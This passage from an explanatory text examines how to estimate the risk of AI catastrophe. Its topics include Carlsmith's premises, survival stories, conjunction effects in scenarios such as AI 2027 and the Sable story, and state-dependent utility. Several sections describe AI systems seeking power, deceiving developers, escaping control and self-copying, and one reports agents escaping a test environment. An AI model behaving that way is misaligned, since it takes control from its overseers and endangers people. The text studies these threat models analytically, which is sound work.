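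People who want to put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI can reply that A is not small. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die during an unnecessary delay, and officials are seldom blamed for deaths that an earlier treatment would have prevented. A restriction may also outlast its reasons, because agencies and established companies come to depend on it. Proving that something does no harm is very hard, as Mazur's apple juice example showed, so a rule that demands such proof may in effect ban even safe systems.

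They can also apply the demand to a pause, which nobody can prove is safe, since a less careful country might take the lead during it. A rule that no policy should go ahead until it is proven safe would exclude both a pause and continued development, yet one of the two will happen. This objection defeats a blanket demand for proof, but not the argument that one mistake would be much worse than the other, which people have to settle by estimating A and B.

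Developers' access to the evidence is a good reason to make them produce it, whoever turns out to be right about A and B. How much they should have to prove is a separate question, and the answer can depend on what they are asking to do and how much would be lost by restricting them. A rule can also shift the burden over time. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would put the burden on the developer at first, and on the government once the period ends. Officials would have at most 90 days to find evidence of danger in a model they had never seen, so the rule would protect the public only if the developer had to hand over its test results on the first day.

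## Arguments that multiply the steps to catastrophe or to survival

Forecasters who cannot find a good reference class for AI can instead break the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step if the earlier ones happen, and multiply those chances. Under the *conjunction rule*, two claims together can never be more probable than either alone, and the product soon becomes small when there are many steps. An outcome that needs six steps has a probability of 26% if the chance of each step is 80%, and 5% if it is 60%.

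Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a vault has six locks. Half of all burglars are experts who open each lock 95% of the time, and the other half are novices who open each lock 25% of the time. A burglar picked at random has a 60% chance of opening any one lock, and multiplying six 60% chances gives 5%. But the chance of opening all six is 37%, because a burglar who has opened the first lock is probably an expert. The chance of opening the second lock after the first is therefore 80%, and by the fifth lock it is 95%.

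The steps to an AI catastrophe may be linked in the same way. If researchers find it hard to give AI systems safe goals, they may also find it hard to correct systems that misbehave. Treating these steps as independent makes the product too low. But a serious accident could also frighten governments into preventing a worse one, and ignoring that kind of link makes the product too high.

### Carlsmith's six premises

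The best-known argument of this type is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power as a means to their goals. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

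| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
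| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone used a system. He was also unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safe. He was cautious about the fifth premise because $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control.

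By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modestly raising the first five figures, for example to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the product. Someone with Greg's break-even probability of 7.5% would oppose a pause if the estimate were 5% and support one if it were 10%, even though none of these changes looks decisive. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

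The last premise depends on values as well as beliefs, as Hana's and Ivo's estimates of P(doom) did. If Ivo accepted the probabilities for the first five premises but thought only half of the possible takeovers would end badly enough to count as a catastrophe, he would report 2.7%. An analyst who wanted to know only his beliefs could use the product of the first five probabilities, 5.4%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and other objections

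Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, and called this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. One of his examples was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore about a 2% chance of the nomination, which Trump won. One surprise does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation assumed that a candidate who had survived five stages would still have only an even chance at the sixth.

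Yudkowsky thought that, besides failing to adjust for earlier steps, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each added step lowers their answer. Someone who never gives any step more than 80% can reach at most about 51% with three steps and 11% with ten. He also pointed out that an outcome may happen without some of the steps.

Of these objections, only the one about other routes concerns the arithmetic, because the probability of those routes has to be added to the product. The others concern whether the conditional probabilities are right. If they are, multiplying them gives the right probability for the route they describe, however many steps it has.

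Carlsmith discussed all these problems. He thought power-seeking scenarios outside his premises might add a percentage point or two. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he chose the figures to be consistent with his earlier ones, and he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. In his defence, forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things would have to happen.

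Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that ruin is *disjunctive*, meaning that many routes lead to it. On his view, survival requires many things to go right. For example, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation with the most advanced AI has to use it well, and the rest of the world has to be in a state where that is enough. If survival has six such requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is 95%. If catastrophe instead requires six steps, each with a 60% chance, its chance is 5%. People reluctant to give high probabilities will therefore exaggerate the danger if they list requirements for survival, and understate it if they list steps to ruin.

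The risk can be low even if there are many routes to catastrophe. A thousand routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, add up to at most 0.1%. Soares also has to show that failing any one requirement would be fatal, since people might recover from some failures. Adding up the routes is arithmetic, but the total depends on how likely each route is and whether anyone could still block it.

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's report, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from less than one in a million to more than 75%, with Soares's the highest. They all reviewed the same argument, so its structure cannot explain much of this spread. Multiplying the probabilities turns large disagreements about the premises into a much larger one about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the six premises 10% gets one in a million, while someone who gives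 each 96% gets 78%.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead describes four main ways humanity could survive the development of AI.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Abilities are improving quickly, with a great deal of money and talent behind them |
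| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research towards extremely powerful AI | The whole world has to agree, although each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | AI systems and people may compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Safeguards have to work almost perfectly for a very long time |

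They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Each step to catastrophe is therefore the failure of something that might have saved us, so adding another survival story can lower the probability of destruction but never raise it.

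The paper works through several imaginary forecasters, whose figures vary widely:

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
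| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and think the risk is significant, at least about 5%. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will hold. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, they must also believe that alignment or oversight would have more than a 75% chance of saving humanity if neither plateau held. That is a strong claim about technology nobody has built, although an optimist with good evidence could accept it.

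The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% describe different events. Carlsmith's figure covers the period to 2070 and includes any permanent disempowerment that counts as a catastrophe. The 6.25%, from Cappelen and colleagues, covers the next few thousand years. It includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excludes cases where AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their personal lives.

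Oversight is much more likely to fail over a longer period. A safeguard with a one in a thousand chance of failing each year has about a 5% chance of failing within 50 years, but about a 95% chance within 3,000. A pessimist about the distant future and an optimist about the next few decades may therefore agree on how reliable the safeguard is.

### What the commentators disputed

Some published commentaries questioned the probabilities being multiplied. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argued that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues replied that peace between countries relies on deterrence, and that people may be unable to deter AI systems much more powerful than themselves. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that unrest over jobs lost to automation could win support for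 a ban on AI research. The reply was that such unrest has usually delayed a technology rather than stopped it, although a New Jersey law inspired partly by fears of automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, questioned whether the list of stories was complete. For example, many AI systems with conflicting goals might keep one another in check, so that humanity survived without a plateau, alignment or human oversight. Counting this as a kind of oversight does not help if the forecaster did not consider it when estimating the chance that oversight would succeed. Adding a story called "anything else" does not help either, because nobody can estimate the chance of something they have not imagined.

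He concluded that multiplying the probabilities that each known survival story fails gives an upper bound on the risk, and that adding up the probabilities of known routes to catastrophe gives a lower bound. Forecasters should calculate both. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that they had missed much. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to skip it, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is, because people have been to many parties but have never seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superintelligence.

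Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, argued that even the upper bound might be too low because some risks build up gradually. Banks, for example, can become fragile together long before a financial crisis. Similarly, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and the armed forces could make society so fragile that a later shock destroys it, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. Cappelen and colleagues replied that, by their definition, AI capable of causing extinction in this way has not reached a technical plateau. But Dung's point applies here too, because the definition helps only if forecasters had gradual collapse in mind when they estimated the chance of a plateau.

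Vredenburgh also raised a difficulty for the precautionary principle, a rule against policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. If each year of AI development carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, 20 years carry a risk of about 9.5%. An official with a fixed limit of 5% would permit each year considered separately but forbid the 20 years considered together. Expected utility is less sensitive to how officials divide up the decision, because a single year of development also brings only part of the benefits.

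### Grossi on risk and uncertainty

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepted the formula but argued that someone who knows nothing about the four stories should not give each a 50% chance. The best tools for controlling powerful AI may be AI systems, which are useful for oversight only if they are aligned. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on such tools, oversight has only a 25% chance once alignment has failed, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI and another third on a research ban, the risk becomes 10.4%.

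These adjustments correct the probabilities being multiplied, and anyone who already took the failure of alignment into account when estimating the chance that oversight works doesn't need them. They also rely on the principle that people who know nothing should divide their credence equally among the possibilities, which Grossi acknowledges is controversial.

Grossi then separates *risk*, where the odds are known, from *uncertainty*, where they are not. Some uncertainty comes from possibilities missing from the forecaster's list. If a forecaster adds one story for everything unknown and gives it a 50% chance, the risk of destruction falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the unknown part contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. He sees no sensible basis for choosing among such figures, and thinks forecasters can only give a P(doom) conditional on an assumption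 about the unknown stories. This is a good reason to publish the assumption next to the number. But an official still has to decide whether to support a pause, and either choice makes more sense at some values of P(doom) than at others.

The effects of an action are also uncertain. A failed attempt at a ban could leave safety researchers with less funding and less experience of advanced systems, and give the AI that eventually emerges a reason to treat people as a threat. Suppose the alignment fan joins a campaign that raises the chance of a ban from 20% to 40%. If the ban still fails, the campaign will have lowered the chance of alignment from 50% to 40% and of oversight from 40% to 30%. The overall risk of destruction then rises slightly, from 21.6% to 22.7%, despite the higher chance of a ban. Anyone using these stories to judge a pause should therefore recalculate every layer, including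 the ones the pause was not meant to change.

### The same futures in both layouts

Anyone with consistent probabilities must get the same answer from both layouts. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 300 of them, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in another 140 a ban stops it. That leaves 560 futures with extremely powerful AI. Its goals keep humanity safe in 336 of them, and oversight works in half of the other 224. The remaining 112 end in catastrophe.

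Someone listing steps to catastrophe would multiply a 56% chance of extremely powerful AI, a 40% chance that its goals are dangerous, and a 50% chance that oversight then fails, which gives an 11.2% chance of catastrophe. Someone listing survival stories would get the same result by multiplying the stories' failure rates of 70%, 80%, 40% and 50%.

However, people asked about AI do not start with a set of 1,000 futures. Suppose Mina answers questions about catastrophe on Monday. On Friday, she estimates the chance that each of four things would save humanity if the earlier ones had failed: 20% for technical barriers, 10% for a ban, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight.

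| | Monday's answer | Implied by Friday's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes extremely powerful | 50% | 72% |
| Its goals are dangerous | 30% | 50% |
| Oversight then fails | 40% | 60% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 21.6% |

On both days, Mina hesitated to call anything speculative likely, which lowered her figure for every step to catastrophe on Monday and for every way of surviving on Friday. Dung's lower and upper bounds differ because some stories about how the future could go are missing. Mina's questions on the two days covered exactly the same futures, so her 6% and 21.6% are not bounds of this kind. She cannot consistently believe both figures in any row.

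### Framing effect or value judgement?

The difference between Mina's two estimates is a framing effect, since her values did not change between Monday and Friday. A vivid story can also affect estimates, whichever layout people use. But people who choose a layout for the answer it gives are expressing their values through that choice. Cappelen and colleagues prefer survival stories partly because these stories require people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity will survive, which can expose unexamined assumptions. But a forecaster who uses survival stories because underestimating the danger seems worse than overestimating it is repeating the mistake Karin made with reference classes.

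Values also help determine which futures count as catastrophes, whether an argument multiplies the steps to catastrophe or to survival. Vredenburgh would include a future in which people survive with extremely low well-being, but Cappelen and colleagues left such futures out of their definition.

To reconcile her two estimates, Mina should go through the table row by row and ask what she was imagining on each day. Perhaps on Monday she pictured only today's leading companies and forgot that others could build powerful AI later. If she settles on 65%, 40% and 50%, her estimate becomes 13%. She should also ask whether either list left out a route to catastrophe or a way to survive. If she shares Greg's values, she can decide about a pause without resolving every row, because accepting Friday's figure in any one row would raise Monday's estimate from 6% to at least 8.6%, above his break-even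 probability of 7.5%.

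## Detailed scenarios and the probabilities readers give them

Mina estimated the probabilities of steps described in bare phrases such as "oversight then fails". But most people first hear about the danger or promise of advanced AI through a story with companies, dates and a chain of causes. Under the conjunction rule, adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, but readers often find the longer version more believable.

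Suppose a burst pipe floods an office on 1% of Mondays, and a flood closes the office 80% of the time. Strikes and power cuts close it on another 1.2% of Mondays. The chance that the office will be closed next Monday is then 2%, and the chance that a flood will close it is 0.8%. A person who is asked only about a closure may think of no particular cause and say 0.5%. Another person, who is asked for the chance of both a flood and a closure, imagines water coming through the ceiling, sees that the office would have to close, and says 3%. Her estimate for both events is too high because she was swayed by the 80% chance that a flood, if it happened, would close the office.

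### Linda and the break with Moscow

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of the students, although it cannot be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

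The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To check this, the psychologists asked other students to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When students instead chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10, the share who made the mistake fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, they placed the combination of a typical symptom and a rare one above the rare one alone 91% of the time.

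At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts in forecasting and planning. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that nobody could have taken the first question to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each person saw only one version.

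Suggesting a motive can have the same effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several things he might have done by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises estimates most when it is plausible but would not have occurred to the reader. Writers of good scenarios look for details of this kind.

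### Imagining an outcome

People can also raise their own estimate of an event's probability by imagining it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some of 97 students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought it more likely than the others did. Students who also had to explain the victory gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. In a second experiment, with 93 students, imagining a good season for a college football team made them more likely to predict a major bowl invitation but did not change their predictions of the team's record.

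Carroll thought people judge an event as more likely when it is easier to imagine. Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed instead that people explain or imagine something by temporarily assuming it is true and judging how well it fits what they know. They become more confident in it partly because they have not done the same for the alternatives.

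Working through a detailed scenario for every alternative can cause a different problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists did this for the futures of Canada and Japan. The probabilities they then gave the scenarios added up to more than 1, which is impossible for mutually exclusive futures. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who had the better forecasting records. They could see how each future might come about, and raised its probability without lowering the others.

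Historians face the same choice when they consider what might have happened. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts committed to a general theory of world politics tended to deny that events could easily have gone differently. Thinking through specific alternatives made them less sure of this, but the more effort they put into it, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives. People may therefore estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe poorly whether they refuse to imagine one or have imagined a dozen.

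### When detail corrects an estimate

The Istanbul answers show that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which was less accurate. Forecasters in the first group may have said 0.14% because they had forgotten about Poland. In that case, the second group's story described a real danger that the first group had missed, and the best response would have been to raise the first group's estimate for a break in relations by any route.

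People tend to underrate possibilities that nobody has listed for them. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. They asked people how often each kind of fault is the reason a car won't start. When the diagram listed six kinds of fault, people attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". The researchers gave other people a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for a total of 39% of failures. "All other problems" now included these three, so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

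Tversky and Koehler explained such results in 1994 with *support theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)),

where s is support. Dividing a description into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts bring more evidence to mind. In one of their experiments, students said on average that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When they gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the total was 73%. The true share was above 90%, so the extra detail made the estimate better. But the students also put deaths from unnatural causes at 32% when asked about them as a whole and at 53% when asked about accidents, homicides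 and the rest separately. There the detail made a bad estimate worse.

Under the formula, a one-sided story can change a reader's decision. Suppose that, for one reader, the phrase "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 15. Her credence in catastrophe is 1/16, or 6.25%, and if she shares Greg's values she will oppose a pause. A story that describes three routes to catastrophe raises the support for catastrophe to 2 and her credence to 2/17, or 11.8%, which is above Greg's break-even probability of 7.5%. If an equally detailed account of how people might avoid catastrophe then doubles the support for the other side, her credence returns to 6.25%.

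### AI 2027 as a forecast

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the company automates its own programming by March 2027, and its researchers find evidence that a later model is working against them. Readers then choose between an ending in which the company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and one in which the company slows down and people survive.

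AI 2027 presented its racing version as the writers' best guess at the time, drawing on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The writers did not expect every detail to be right. Few people who know only the title will realise that some of the writers' median dates for the main milestones were later than the dates in the story. The two can differ because the most likely single year can come before the median.

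Suppose a reader gives the theft, the March 2027 date, the discovery and the decision to keep racing a 30% chance each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The four together then have a 0.8% chance. She can still consistently give a 25% chance to AI taking over by some route before 2040. Showing that the theft is unlikely therefore gives her little reason to lower the 25%, unless most other routes also depend on a theft. Finding the whole story gripping is likewise no reason for a friend to give it more than 0.8%.

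Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, complained that the scenario reads like a thriller and depends on a long chain of uncertain developments. This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a prediction, but a weaker objection to the claim that AI could take over. The blogger titotal criticized the forecasts behind the scenario's dates. One of the models assumed that progress would accelerate so sharply that changing the starting level of AI ability hardly affected the predicted date. This criticism matters more for a decision about a pause, because the assumption affects every future the model can produce.

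In early 2026, the writers graded their 2025 predictions. They found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the story and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. If everything continued at that rate, programming would be automated in early 2028 instead of March 2027. That is a respectable record for forecasts of a fast-moving field, though the writers graded themselves.

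How strongly these grades support the ending depends on what people who reject it would have predicted for 2025. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that people who disagreed about long-run risk made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. He compares this to standing at the start of a curve that may stay flat or grow exponentially. If the 2025 results were 1.5 times as probable on the writers' view as on a sceptic's, someone who gave the writers' view a 5% chance should raise that to only 7.3%. Most of the support for the later steps, in which AI systems deceive their developers and then defeat them, has to come from other evidence.

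### The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky had warned readers about futurists who add details to their predictions. In 2025, he and Soares included a long, detailed story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which escapes the company's control, copies itself, recruits human helpers and releases an engineered virus. People come to rely on AI for cures and eventually lose everything.

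Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the route is not, and they do not claim that events will follow this scenario. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They think we can likewise predict that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, even if we do not know how it would do so.

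This defence is consistent with the conjunction rule, but we know from physics and long experience that ice melts, regardless of any story about the molecules. The prediction about superintelligence also needs support independent of the story, and the book argues for it in other chapters. A reader who skips the story of Sable should therefore end up with nearly the same credence in the prediction. The exception is a reader who thought that a program without a body could not hurt anybody, because the story adds a possibility they had missed, as restoring an omitted branch does in a fault tree.

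Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review that the story needs one AI to leap far ahead in ability very suddenly, and that the book does not properly argue for such a leap. Her objection would matter little if the leap were a detail like Sable's name, but if most routes to extinction need it, doubts about the leap should also lower a reader's credence in the conclusion. A reader who thinks weaker systems would misbehave first, giving people time to respond, would then be rejecting a large share of the possible stories along with the leap.

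A real event can match one part of a story without confirming the rest. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, which may remind a reader of Sable. The escape is good evidence that AI systems can get out of such environments, but escapes like this are part of many different possible futures, and this one is much weaker evidence about the virus in the story.

### Stories in which everything goes well

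In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei described what powerful AI could do if things go right. He suggested it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and so prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also discussed mental health, poverty, government and the meaning of work. He was less confident about government, since he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by default.

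The essay describes a good future without claiming that it will arrive, but a reader who enjoys it may overestimate the probability of the whole scenario, just as a frightened reader may with Sable. For all of it to happen, AI has to become powerful enough, its ideas have to succeed in clinical trials, poor countries have to get the treatments, and people have to keep control of AI in the meantime. The essay can also correct an estimate that is too low. A reader who pictured advanced AI as a better chatbot may never have considered that it might cure diseases, and the essay explains how it could.

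A story about cures can also change a reader's utilities, which may be reasonable, because people often do not know how much they would value an outcome until someone describes it. Suppose the essay persuades Greg that a pause would reduce a good outcome's value to him by 4% instead of 2%. His break-even probability then rises from 7.5% to about 14%, even if his credence in catastrophe stays the same. A vivid account of extinction could shift his utilities the other way by making him consider grandchildren he had left out.

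### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

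Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The median rose 20 points because the survey offered only seven ranges and enough people near the middle moved up to the next one.

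The change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have learned an argument that the experts already knew, or they may have been more easily swayed.

People also became more confident in their answers, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares consider this a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But in the experiments Koehler reviewed, people became more confident after merely imagining or explaining a possibility, so higher confidence does not show that people had received better evidence.

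The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or higher. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares was himself the speaker. The study also had no comparison group, such as an audience that heard an equally good speaker argue that AI will be safe. Some attendees gave higher estimates after the event, but the study can't show whether the arguments, the examples or the company of worried people caused the change.

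Random assignment can at least show whether a message changes readers' views. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. A headline contains little detail, so mentioning a danger seems to be enough to raise some concern. To find out what detail adds, researchers would have to give one group a bare claim of catastrophe, another the argument for it and a third a detailed scenario, then repeat the test with a good outcome.

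### Estimates that depend on the answer sheet

The choice of possible answers can change an estimate far more than a talk does. As part of its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks it asked experts and superforecasters about. The public's median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the researchers asked these people again, this time with a list of eight or ten unlikely events and their true probabilities, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

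The two figures differ by a factor of 600,000, though nobody had offered a new argument about AI. Greg would make the same choice with either figure, because both are below his break-even probability of 7.5%. Farah, whose break-even probability is about four in a million, would pause at 2% and proceed at 1 in 30 million. People with her values are often told that they need not worry about precise probabilities, but here the choice of answer sheet determines whether they would pause or proceed.

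The second figure can seem more trustworthy because people had more information when they gave it. Rodriguez and Harris describe a case where more information did help. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

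But when the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list they had shown the public, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely". Karger also recalls an official who said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, then put its probability at about 15%. If people can use numbers this far apart to express the same attitude, an analyst should ask each person to compare the event with common and rare events of known probability before putting their number into a formula. At the time of the interview, the Institute had not tried the list on superforecasters or experts, so those groups' figures of 0.38% and 3% may also depend on the format.

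### Checking a story before believing it

Before reading a scenario, a reader can write down how likely they think its outcome is. Afterwards, they can estimate the probability of the outcome by any route, and the probability of the outcome by the route in the story. If the second estimate is higher than the first, the two are inconsistent, because the first already includes the story's route. If the reader now thinks the outcome is more likely than they did before reading, they should be able to name what they learned, such as a route they had not thought of or a fact they can check.

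Readers can also test a scenario by changing its details. For example, the thief in *AI 2027* could be a criminal gang instead of China, or the key date could be 2031. If the changed story seems just as likely, the original details cannot have been very probable, because the probabilities of the original and all its substitutes can't total more than 100%. If a change makes the ending much less likely, the reader has found an assumption worth arguing about.

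The test that best matches the evidence is to describe the alternatives to a story in as much detail as the story itself. Someone who has read 50 pages on how AI takes over could write a few pages on how it fails to, perhaps because a clumsy early attempt frightens governments or because customers will not buy systems they cannot trust. A reader of Amodei's essay could write about drugs that fail in trials and governments that use AI to watch their citizens. The reader then divides 1,000 imagined futures among all these stories, leaving some for futures nobody has described. If Tetlock's experts had done this, their probabilities could not have added up to more than 100%.

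Counting futures may also reduce ordinary conjunction errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% made this error. That share fell to 11% when respondents first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

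The reader still has to decide how finely to divide each side, and people tend to assign more of the 1,000 futures to a side with a longer list. The fault-tree results also suggest that most people will set aside too few of the 1,000 for scenarios nobody has described. It is worth dividing the futures again using a different list, preferably one written by someone who expects the opposite outcome. If a reader with Greg's values gets 20 catastrophes from one list and 50 from the other, both are below his threshold of 75, and he can stop. If he gets 50 and 150, he should find out which entries account for the extra 100 before he takes a side on the pause.

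## Why choices alone cannot reveal beliefs when utility depends on the state

The public's median estimate of extinction risk can fall by a factor of 600,000 because of a list of examples, so one might try to infer people's credences from what they do instead of what they say. Ramsey and Savage showed how to do this, but the inference requires the extra assumption that money, or whatever else people bet with, is worth the same to them however events turn out. If the same good is worth different amounts to them in different states of the world, they have a *state-dependent utility*, and their choices are consistent with many different credences.

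### An insurance policy that fits any credence

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he did not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence that he will recover must be 90%.

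But she might enjoy money more if her husband were well enough to share it. If a dollar is worth k times as much to her when he recovers, her credence in his recovery is 9/(9 + k).

| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he does not | Her credence that he will recover |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 2 times as much | 82% |
| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 81 times as much | 10% |

Offering her other policies would not show which row is right, because every row predicts the same choice about every policy. The proof is short. Suppose a person's credence in state s is p(s), and the utility of getting x in that state is u(s, x). The person ranks options by the sum of p(s)·u(s, x) over all the states. Now take any other set of probabilities q that is positive wherever p is, and define a new utility

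v(s, x) = [p(s)/q(s)]·u(s, x).

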